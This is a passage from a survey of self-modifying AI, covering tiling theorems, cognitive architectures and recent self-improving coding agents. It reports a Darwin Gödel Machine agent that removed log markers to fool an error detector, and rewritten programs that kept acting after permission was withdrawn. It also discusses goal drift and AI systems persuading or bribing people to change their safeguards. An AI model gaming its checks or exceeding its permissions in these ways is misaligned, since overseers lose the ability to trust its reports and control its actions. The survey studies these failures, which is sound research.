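where $u$ is utility and $p$ is the agent's prior. An agent like this can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, can't remember its first press, and knows on each occasion which press it is making. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with probability $q$, red is worth $5q$ and green $10(1-q)$. It presses red whenever $q$ is above two-thirds.

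The second theorem simply assumes such failures away, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying for that reason. The third theorem spells out what the agent must believe about its own reasoning. Suppose that in the evening the greenhouse program could solder a switch so that it will open the vents in the morning, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. The argument against doing so has five steps:

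1. Soldering the switch is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder it and then opening the vents in the morning anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an evening action, other than self-modification, and a morning action.
3. The program expects to do at least as well by taking the best evening action and then doing *whatever* the calculation of the best combination selects for the morning. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
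4. The ordinary morning choice will agree with that calculation, so the program won't fail to coordinate with itself.
5. The program is certain that it will make its ordinary morning choice, though it doesn't know which action that will be. Supposing it therefore changes nothing.

So soldering the switch is worth no more than the best ordinary action. This result improves on the first theorem because the program doesn't need to predict its morning choice.

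However, the theorem makes narrow assumptions about the successor. A modification may fix the response to only one other observation. It must be certain to work, and the response it forces can't be another modification. The theorem doesn't cover replacing the whole program, as a Gödel machine might. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the first of these limits considerably, but doubt it will disappear for agents that learn. An agent can't discover how good a permanent change was, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

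Also, the theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent that is indifferent to modifying itself may still do so and lose a safety property that its utility function doesn't reward.

Demski and colleagues present all of this as preliminary and single out two weaknesses in the proof. First, step 3 requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. Second, the proof needs the agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs. Christiano's system could handle these, but no computer could run that system.

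They would like to use logical induction instead, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. The agent should be able to use what it works out later, as it would use evidence about a biased coin. In the coin game above, if the predictor also takes that evidence into account, the agent should pay only if its estimated probability of heads is below $10/11$.

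Size is also a problem. An updateless agent has to consider every state of belief it might have been in, but a statement listing all of an inductor's probabilities is much longer than any statement to which the inductor currently gives a probability. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, together with some further conditions, will lead to a better theorem, which they expect to be "still woefully unrealistic".

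### Attempts to relax the assumptions

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, claims to remove the need for perfect knowledge in step 3. If the agent misjudges its future choice by up to $\varepsilon$, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof. As the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results, its average error tends to zero.

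An average that tends to zero still allows infinitely many errors. If the agent misjudged a rewrite at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make only 10 errors in the first 1,000 steps, and the average would keep falling. This is good enough when errors cause small losses, but not when the losses are irreversible. The strongest version of the result also requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, which would be reckless if some combinations could burn down a greenhouse. The proof also assumes that predecessor and successor share one logical inductor, so it would need rewriting for a successor with its own beliefs.

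Demski has meanwhile turned to that kind of successor, and to agents that do update on what they observe. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

*what comes with cheap math* reports on two months of work in 2026 on trust between logical inductors. Language models wrote most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, a proof assistant. The checks guarantee that each proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the claim in English, and the researchers had already found several large mismatches. The post also notes that its mathematical model leaves out updateless reasoning and self-fulfilling predictions, and that it covers only the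 choice of a good objective for the AI, not whether training would produce a system that pursues it.

### How the proposals compare

The table covers the proposals that deal with whole sequences of successors or choices. A successor is "equally strong" if it doesn't have to use weaker axioms or a worse method of reasoning.

| Proposal | Unlimited generations? | Equally strong successors? | Works with limited computation? |
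|---|---|---|---|
| Endless series of systems | Yes | Yes, but the agent believes that set theory is inconsistent | No limit on the search for proofs |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes, but conclusions hold only for an unknown number of steps | No limit on the search for proofs |
| Model polymorphism | Yes, with an infinite hierarchy of assumptions | Yes | A computer can check the proofs, but the search has no limit |
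| Probabilistic truth predicate | No result for agents | Beliefs about itself are almost exact | No |
| Logical induction | A fixed number of steps, in Eisenstat's result | Only trusts replacements it can calculate in advance | Computable, but the guarantees hold only in the long run |
| Demski and colleagues, third theorem | Each modification may change only one future choice | Yes, the later self uses the same decision rule | No |
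| *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* | Claimed on average, for the same kind of modification | Yes, if both share one inductor | Claimed, after enough learning |

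## How do other cognitive architectures use a self-model?

A cognitive architecture is a design for a complete thinking system, covering perception, memory, learning and action. The system has to choose each action in time, with the hardware it has, so it can rarely wait for a proof. Its self-model is usually partial and may be wrong, and the designers have to decide which of its own parts the system may change.

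### AERA, a self-model made of small pieces

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Schmidhuber and Steunebrink, who had built part of a Gödel machine, also co-wrote it. AERA starts with a small amount of hand-written code, the "seed", and learns the rest as tiny programs called models, of which there may be thousands.

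Each model links two patterns, and the system uses it for both prediction and planning. In the greenhouse, one model might link "the vents open" to "the temperature falls within ten minutes". When the first pattern occurs, the system predicts the second. When the second pattern is a goal, the system makes the first a sub-goal.

Every time a model makes a prediction, AERA's fixed core, the executive, records the prediction as a new input, like a thermometer reading. AERA can therefore learn models about its own models. If the vents fail to cool the greenhouse whenever it is hotter outside than inside, AERA can learn that the vents model will fail under that condition, and this second model then suppresses the first. The executive also records successes, failures and how late the system's jobs are running. AERA's self-model consists of these records and the models learned from them, and contains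 no complete description of the program.

A model's influence depends partly on its reliability,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{e^+}{e+1},$$

where $e$ is the number of predictions it has made and $e^+$ is the number that were correct. A model that was right eight times out of nine has a reliability of 0.8. One that was right the only time it was tried has 0.5. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, its predictions become "silent", which means that AERA still checks them but doesn't act on them. Below a second threshold, AERA deletes the model.

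AERA looks for new models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for something that came before the surprise and tentatively treats it as the cause. Nivel and colleagues argue that such a system doesn't need the Gödel machine's protection against destructive rewrites, because it changes in very small steps, gives new models little influence at first, and removes bad ones through experience. This is a good argument for mistakes the system can detect and survive. But AERA removes a model only after it fails, and in a greenhouse the first failure might kill the plants.

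The executive and the management of the system's motivations stay fixed, because a system that could rewrite its motivations might escape its designers' constraints. The programmer supplies top-level goals, called drives, some of which act as constraints. Hand-written models specify which observable events count as satisfying a drive.

These protections have two gaps. First, a drive that depends on an observable signal is open to the tampering described earlier. One drive in AERA's demonstration was to please an interviewer, and success meant that the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. Second, the system may lower the priority of some drives when it runs short of computing power. If the 40-degree limit were one of them, an overloaded greenhouse program might neglect the limit without rewriting it.

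### Learning to conduct an interview

The AERA prototype, S1, watched two people talk through avatars in a virtual room with objects on a table between them. It received data on their head and hand movements, the words from a speech recogniser, and the pitch and timing of their speech. Afterwards it took either role in the conversation, with a human in the other.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
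|---|---|---|
| Task | Getting a partner to move cubes and spheres | An interview about recycling |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 learned to take turns, point at objects, build sentences and work out what "it" referred to. It also handled a situation it hadn't seen before, in which a human interviewee deliberately spent too long on the first questions. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted the interviewee.

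This was an impressive result for 2013, especially with so little hand-written knowledge. But in the first experiment S1 watched two of its own developers, and in the second it practised with one of the people it had watched. Nivel and colleagues concluded that S1 made no errors by inspecting videos of the sessions, and supported this with a statistical comparison of the timing of events. They expect the same methods to work on many other tasks, but these experiments tested only conversations of this type.

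The demonstration also used only part of the self-model. S1 learned when its own models would work, for example that it had to grab an object before moving it. It did not use self-modelling to manage its own processing, although the software already included that function. The experiments therefore did not show how well AERA would control itself under pressure.

### NARS and goals that drift

AERA's designers took one of their starting points from the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. Wang's own system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. None of the beliefs it learns is beyond revision. Each has a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence:

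$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}.$$

Here $w$ is the amount of evidence, $w^+$ is the part of that evidence that supports the belief, and $k$ is a constant, usually 1. If the greenhouse program opened the vents early on nine of ten cold mornings, its belief that it opens them early on cold mornings has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of $10/11$, or about 0.91.

NARS treats beliefs about itself like its other beliefs. Its self-model is a concept called SELF, which starts out linked to the operations NARS can carry out and gains further beliefs from experience. These beliefs may be incomplete or contradictory, and they compete with all other beliefs for memory and processing time. NARS can learn new skills and revise what it believes about its abilities, but its rules of inference and basic control routine stay fixed.

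The goals of NARS are much less stable. Suppose it has the goal of a large harvest and believes that warmth increases the harvest. It derives the goal of keeping the greenhouse warm, which then has its own priority. NARS doesn't check every later decision about warmth against the harvest, and the original goal may lose priority or drop out of memory. If the grower switches to a variety that grows better in cool air, NARS may go on pursuing warmth for some time. Psychologists describe something similar in people, such as a man who starts saving to buy a house and becomes a miser.

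Wang accepts this drift as a consequence of limited knowledge and resources. To guarantee that a derived goal always serves the original one, the system would have to foresee all the derived goal's consequences, which it can't. He also sees some independence in derived goals as part of what makes a system adaptive and original. He expects designers to influence a system through its initial goals and then through its education, much as parents influence a child.

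NARS therefore has no guarantee like the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent keeps its goal because it correctly predicts what each successor will do. Wang is right that a real system can't predict this so well. But his approach makes safety depend on teachers who notice a bad goal in time and can still correct it, which is harder if the system learns quickly or where nobody is watching.

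### GOLEM and its fixed judge

A system that gradually rewrites its own code can also drift away from its original goals through the unintended effects of its revisions. AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed this in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008).

His GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, is designed to prevent this. It can be wrapped around many kinds of AI system, and it separates the parts that may change from the parts that judge the changes. In the greenhouse, the loop would work as follows:

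1. An operating program runs the greenhouse, and GOLEM stores a record of what happens.
2. A search program proposes a new version of the operating program or of itself.
3. A predictor uses the record to estimate what would happen under the old and new versions.
4. A fixed goal evaluator scores the predicted outcomes.
5. A fixed tester installs the new version if its expected score is higher.

GOLEM's self-model consists of its stored record, the candidate programs and forecasts of what each program would do. Goertzel (2014) gives what he calls an informal but careful argument that such a system may keep its initial goals while its intelligence increases radically.

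The argument depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the present program harvests 1,000 kilograms, and the predictor gives a new version a 70% chance of harvesting 1,100 and a 30% chance of 900. The expected harvest is 1,040 kilograms, so the tester accepts the new version. If the true chance of 1,100 is only 40%, the expected harvest is 980 and the change is a mistake. A better search program will also be better at finding candidates that score well only because the predictor is wrong about them.

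The fixed parts also limit GOLEM. It can't replace its tester with a faster or more discerning one, and its evaluator can't adopt a better way of describing the world. When the rest of the system adopts one, somebody has to translate the goal into it, as in the earlier tomato example, because an evaluator that could translate the goal itself would no longer be fixed.

### Goals about how goals may change

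Goertzel has since become sceptical of fixed parts, and argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) that they won't hold in systems at or above the human level. The adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also get people to change a part that it can't change itself, through requests, bribes or negotiation. A second AI acting as a guardian helps only if its own motivations are suitable.

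He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its goals may change. One kind aims for goals that eventually stop changing. The other, "moderated goal evolution", lets goals keep changing, but only gradually.

The first kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let $F$ be the rule that takes the system's present state to its next one, and let $d$ measure the distance between two states. If there is a number $c < 1$ such that

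$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\,d(x, y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

then repeated use of $F$ leads to a single state that $F$ leaves unchanged. (Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over states.) If the first rewrite moves the system a distance of 1 and $c$ is 0.9, the next moves it at most 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. All the rewrites together can never move it further than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

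The goals converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they end up near the original ones. It implies that every starting goal leads to the same final goal. If two greenhouse programs follow the same rule and their goals start a distance of 1 apart, those goals are at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, apart after 50 rewrites. The designers' choice of initial goal would then hardly matter, unless they also built it into the rule.

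For gradual change, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which states that any continuous rule mapping a suitable set of states into itself leaves at least one state unchanged. The theorem gives no method for finding that state, though approximate versions can find one that the rule barely changes. In Goertzel's application, the unchanged state is a pattern of behaviour in which the goals may still change gradually. Goertzel argues that pursuing such a metagoal would also push a system towards understanding itself.

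In the most flexible version, the system may also gradually change its measure of distance. If each rewrite may stretch that measure by 1%, then after 70 rewrites a change that counts as small can be about twice as large as at the start. Even with a fixed measure, the system's goals can slowly change into any others, so the main benefit of small changes is that people have time to notice them.

Goertzel only sketches his proofs and doesn't expect the problem to have a fully general and realistic solution. He hopes that metagoals will strongly bias a system towards its creators' guidelines, and suggests that a system keep its goals steady when it is very uncertain. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) add that such work leaves open whether a system can still learn reliably after changing itself.

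### Do agents built on language models have a self-model?

An agent built on a language model consists of the model, whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights, and ordinary code that calls the model, stores the agent's memories and runs its tools. The agent can read this code as text, and some agents rewrite it. The agent can't read the weights this way because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they are far too large to fit into the text that a model can process at once.

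A model's self-knowledge therefore consists mostly of forecasts of its behaviour or summaries of its abilities, and the evidence on how it gets this knowledge conflicts. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found no such advantage. A model that reports being uncertain may only be repeating how people write when they are uncertain. AERA's records of itself are more trustworthy in this respect, because its executive produces them as AERA's models run.

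*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes similar records for a language-model agent. The self-model lists the agent's identity, goals, abilities, limits, uncertainty and history. The language model may interpret and summarise these records, but outside services write the authoritative entries. For example, estimates of ability come from test results, and permissions come from signed files. The agent may propose changes to its prompts, skills and even weights, but it can't alter its evaluator, its permissions, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. Yang, who works for a company, has not reported an implementation.

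### A threshold for self-improvement?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system needs a certain level of self-modelling, the "introspection threshold", before each new version can bring a real gain without outside help. Below that level, errors accumulate and progress stalls. The idea comes from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

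The evidence is consistent with the conjecture, but also with other explanations. Language models that repeatedly revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds, but poor feedback could explain this just as well. There is also no measure of the threshold, so nobody can say how close a given system is to it. Under the formal version of the conjecture, a certain architecture is necessary for improvement but may not be sufficient.

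One of their theorems is supposed to establish this necessity. It states that a program able to make any chosen change to itself must contain a compressed description of itself and a part that expands it. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the program supplies its code, so the program can't use the easiest method, reading its code from memory or a file. The proof also assumes that a program changes itself by writing out its entire successor, but a program that changes one number in memory doesn't need to describe the rest.

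Another theorem states that a program with this architecture can reach every possible program through a series of rewrites. But as Zhang and colleagues define a rewrite, the program's own modification routine determines its only successor. Their definition allows a routine that always returns the program unchanged, and a program with that routine never reaches any other. The proof works only if somebody can choose a new routine along the way, so it shows only that suitable routines could rewrite any part of the code.

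The equivalence with the Gödel machine described earlier is sound but adds little, because a program given the Gödel machine's own parts accepts rewrites under the same condition by definition. The global optimality theorem then applies to the program too, under all the same assumptions. Neither the equivalence nor the theorem applies to a language model that accepts changes without proof.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no safety rule written into a program's code is guaranteed to survive, so people have to enforce such rules from outside. The claim about code is too strong if it means that every such program can lose its rules, because a program will keep any rule that its modification routine never touches. Outside enforcement is still sensible when nobody can predict a system's future rewrites, and Yang's design relies on it. But Goertzel's objection applies too, because an agent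 that can't change its evaluator may still persuade a person to change it.

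## What happens when tests replace proofs?

A system can also change itself first and find out afterwards whether the change helped. Schmidhuber used this approach before he designed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber (2017) dates to 1994, lets a learner rewrite its own policy and later undoes any rewrite after which reward did not come faster. Most recent coding agents named after the Gödel machine also rely on trial and error, with a language model writing the changes.

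### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that can never start again. Before it changes part of its policy, it saves the old version. From time to time it sets a checkpoint, which records the time and the total reward so far.

At each check, the algorithm calculates the average reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint and compares it with the average since the checkpoint before that. If the later average is not higher, the algorithm restores the policy from the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the ones that remain. When it finishes, the surviving checkpoints $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ satisfy

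$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_2)}{t-v_2} < \cdots$$

where $R(t)$ is the total reward up to the present time $t$.

Suppose the greenhouse program made change A on day 100 and change B on day 200, with a checkpoint just before each. It had harvested 100 kilograms by day 100, 220 by day 200 and 330 by day 300, when it runs a check:

| Period | Harvest | Average per day |
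|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 330 kg in 300 days | 1.10 kg |
| Since change A | 230 kg in 200 days | 1.15 kg |
| Since change B | 110 kg in 100 days | 1.10 kg |

The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A, because the average since A is higher than the average over the program's whole life.

A's average includes the time after B, so whatever A led to counts for or against it. The average also includes the time the program spent on learning. The Gödel machine's target theorem has both features. The learning method can be part of the policy, in which case the learner can change how it changes itself.

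But the Gödel machine needs a proof about the future before it rewrites anything, whereas the success-story algorithm needs no axioms and uses only the past. Between checks, the learner assumes that the changes that have survived will stay useful, and it has only one history to judge them by. If a hard winter brought the greenhouse's total to 390 kilograms by day 400, the average since A would be 0.967 kilograms a day, below the 0.975 average over the program's whole life. The algorithm would then undo A, even though the weather caused the drop.

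Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee ever-increasing reward or the best policy, and that nobody can say in general how quickly it will improve a learner. A learner that never changes also satisfies the criterion. The larger safety problem is that restoring an old policy doesn't reverse what the newer one did. If change B had killed the plants, undoing B would not bring them back.

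### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model can propose much more sensible changes to a program than random search can. For example, the Gödel Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a language model to rewrite its own code while that code is running. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added an archive of earlier versions in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, so a bad rewrite doesn't end a line of development.

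Their system improves a coding agent built on a language model. The agent can edit its prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things, but the model's weights stay the same. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
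2. The parent's logs from earlier tests serve as the basis for a proposal, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child does well enough, it gets another 50, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the system discards it.

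The last step is a very weak filter. A child that scores worse than its parent can stay, because it may contain an idea that becomes useful later. The score affects only how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent the designers pick at the end. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

The designers used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to make changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agents had improved as follows:

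| Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset of up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Some of these improvements also helped other models. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the designers replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

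The two Polyglot rows show a weakness of selecting agents by their test scores. The gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search but only 16.5 on the whole set. An agent can score highest partly because it suits the particular tasks or was lucky on them. The 16.5-point gain is still large, and versions of the system without an archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse.

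The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees for only 80 proposals. Two weeks is still negligible compared with the search times of AIXI*tl* or HSEARCH.

### An agent that defeated its error detector

The designers also tried to use the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes claimed to have run tests or used other tools when it had not. They scored the agents with a detector that relied on markers in the agents' logs. Zhang and colleagues report that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the fault from the detector without fixing it.

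The delusion box illustrates this kind of tampering. A search that tries enough edits and favours high scores will tend to keep any edit that raises the score, including one that breaks the measurement, even if the agent doesn't understand the detector or want to deceive it. Although the detector was outside the agent's control, the agent could change the code that produced the detector's evidence.

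The designers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make misaligned behaviour worse with each generation.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming is also good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found this to be only weakly true. Some agents with high scores had poor descendants, and some with modest scores had excellent ones. Schmidhuber helped design the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is named after Julian Huxley, the biologist who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

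The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's promise by adding up the results of its whole clade:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and all its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants passed 10 of 40, while agent B passed 9 of 20 and its descendants 27 of 40. A's own score is higher, 60% against 45%. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, passed only 22 of 60 tasks (37%), while B's passed 36 of 60 (60%). The system would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. It chooses by Thompson sampling, so a clade with few results can still be chosen.

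In the designers' experiments, this estimate correlated with later success at 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. The measures that two earlier systems used had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can leave a failing agent and go back to a more promising one. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine.

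Its best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the two earlier systems. The set seems to have had 60 tasks, so the agents solved 34, 30 and 32 respectively. A lead of two tasks is weak evidence of a better agent. The designers also report using 2.38 times less processor time, which is more impressive. When they moved an evolved agent to a stronger model and a different set of tasks, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

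Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true promise of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, every test is repeatable, each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none of it. These assumptions remove much of what the original design had to deal with. A Gödel machine has one life, in which a bad action may be irreversible and every step of proof search takes time. The real system also has to estimate a clade's promise from the descendants it has already tested, because the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet.

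### Hyperagents, which also edit the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a procedure written by its designers to turn test results into instructions for the next change. The agents can't edit this procedure, and it suits only programming. Getting better at reviewing research papers would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the improver into the editable program. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The designers compared hyperagents with the original Darwin Gödel Machine and with a version that they had adapted by hand to each new kind of task. The table gives the median test scores of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

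| Task | First agent | Original system | Adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did clearly better than the original system, but their lead over the adapted one was not statistically significant. They are still useful because they don't need to be adapted by hand. The zeros in the first row make the progress look larger than it was, because the first agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format. In programming, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot set, which is comparable to the original system's result.

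To find out whether the meta agents had become better at improving things, the designers moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
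| Both | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that something general in the meta agent had carried over. The evolved meta agents had written themselves code to track scores over time and keep notes. According to one note, accuracy in paper review had fallen from 61% to 52% because the latest version accepted 94% of the papers, so the previous change had gone too far.

The advantage may be only a head start. When the designers let everything evolve for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

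### What these systems keep and what they lose

All these designs let a program change the code that governs its behaviour, and some let it change how it makes further changes. They differ in how much they leave fixed and in what a change has to achieve:

| | What may change | What stays fixed | What a change needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All the software, including the proof searcher | The hardware | A proof, in advance, that it is worth making |
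| Success-story algorithm | The policy, which may include the learning method | The rule for undoing changes | Faster reward since the change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, the tests, the archive and the procedure for proposing changes | Code that runs and can still edit code |
| Hyperagents | The code of the task agent and the meta agent | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | A test result, which affects how often the new version becomes a parent |

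Unlike a Gödel machine, the coding agents have no formal description of themselves from which they could derive the effects of a rewrite. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives the example of an extra testing tool. It would seem to help any coding agent, but it may confuse one whose model or task it doesn't suit, so the only way to know whether it helps is to try it.

Systems that rely on tests also have no guarantee about later rewrites. The global optimality theorem covers all the consequences of a rewrite, including further rewrites, but a benchmark score covers only the tasks the agent attempted. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes descendants into account, but only those it has already produced.

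Systems that test their changes instead of proving them can use improvements that nobody could prove useful, which the Gödel machine has to ignore. They can also discard a bad version, because they keep its ancestors in an archive. This protection works as long as the agents act only in a test environment that the designers can reset, but it would not undo damage that a version had already done outside.

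Another limit is the unchanged language model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a single frozen model play text-based games, rewrite the code around itself and revise its strategy for rewriting that code. Average progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult sets of games. It did not improve on the hardest set, because the model was too weak and the scores gave it too little information. Zhou also cites work in which such rewriting did no better than giving the model more attempts at each task.

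The choice of model also makes it hard to compare these systems by score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that solved 78.3% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the same set. The two used different models, so the figures don't show which method of self-improvement is better. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also think many models probably saw SWE-bench tasks in training.

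### Does safe behaviour survive self-improvement?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026). They started with small programs that carried out requests only when they had permission. These programs handled login sessions, wrote files, used tools or acted on a user's consent. Language models then rewrote them over many generations, usually so that they would need fewer resources to run. The environment kept its own record of what each program did, so a program could not hide a forbidden action. To count as fully correct, a program also had to complete all the permitted work, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

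A sensible shortcut can become dangerous. Suppose the greenhouse program has to check whether it may draw water from the village well. The original version checks every time. A more efficient version stores the answer and checks again only when the grower's permit gets a new number. This version passes every test. Then the village council gains the power to withdraw permission without changing the permit number. When the council does so, the more efficient version keeps drawing water.

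The researchers introduced such changes after four generations, in 72 histories. Three models had done the rewriting. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced by then, 22 became unsafe, although all 24 had passed all the earlier tests. Those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone instead, and those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct in every history.

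It was usually easy to repair the unsafe programs, but a repair didn't always take effect. In another 48 histories, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of them, the system kept selecting the same unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing, even though the archive contained a correct one. The unsafe program still had the high score it had earned under the old rules. The researchers also continued the search for a shorter time with and without updated scores:

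| Result in 48 histories | Old scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the expanded tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the expanded tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events | 25 | 3 |

Retesting helped a great deal, but three programs still passed the expanded tests and failed on combinations that those tests had missed.

A system can also detect a failure without correcting it. Many improvement loops keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even when the current program is itself unsafe. In 14 such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original always did.

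Which program the models edited also mattered. The models had six generations to repair 42 failed programs. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original program. Most of this difference came from one weaker model.

Safe systems could still produce useful savings. In the largest comparison, systems that ran all the tests at every generation ended with fully correct programs that used over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals. That figure excludes the resources used for testing, which may exceed the savings if a program is used only briefly.

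Zhang and colleagues studied small programs with exact rules, a correct starting point and reliable tests. The experiment gives little evidence about an agent that tries to get round its tests, or about goals that nobody can write down exactly. Its results about stale scores are still worrying, because the problem can arise without bad intentions and applies to any archive that stores old results.

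The failure also closely resembles the earlier one in which a Gödel machine deleted its spare copies of the 40-degree limit. In both cases, false assumptions made a check look like wasted effort. Tests have an advantage because engineers can add a new case and run them again. If a Gödel machine had a false axiom, somebody would need to notice the error and correct it from outside.

### Self-improvement through a company

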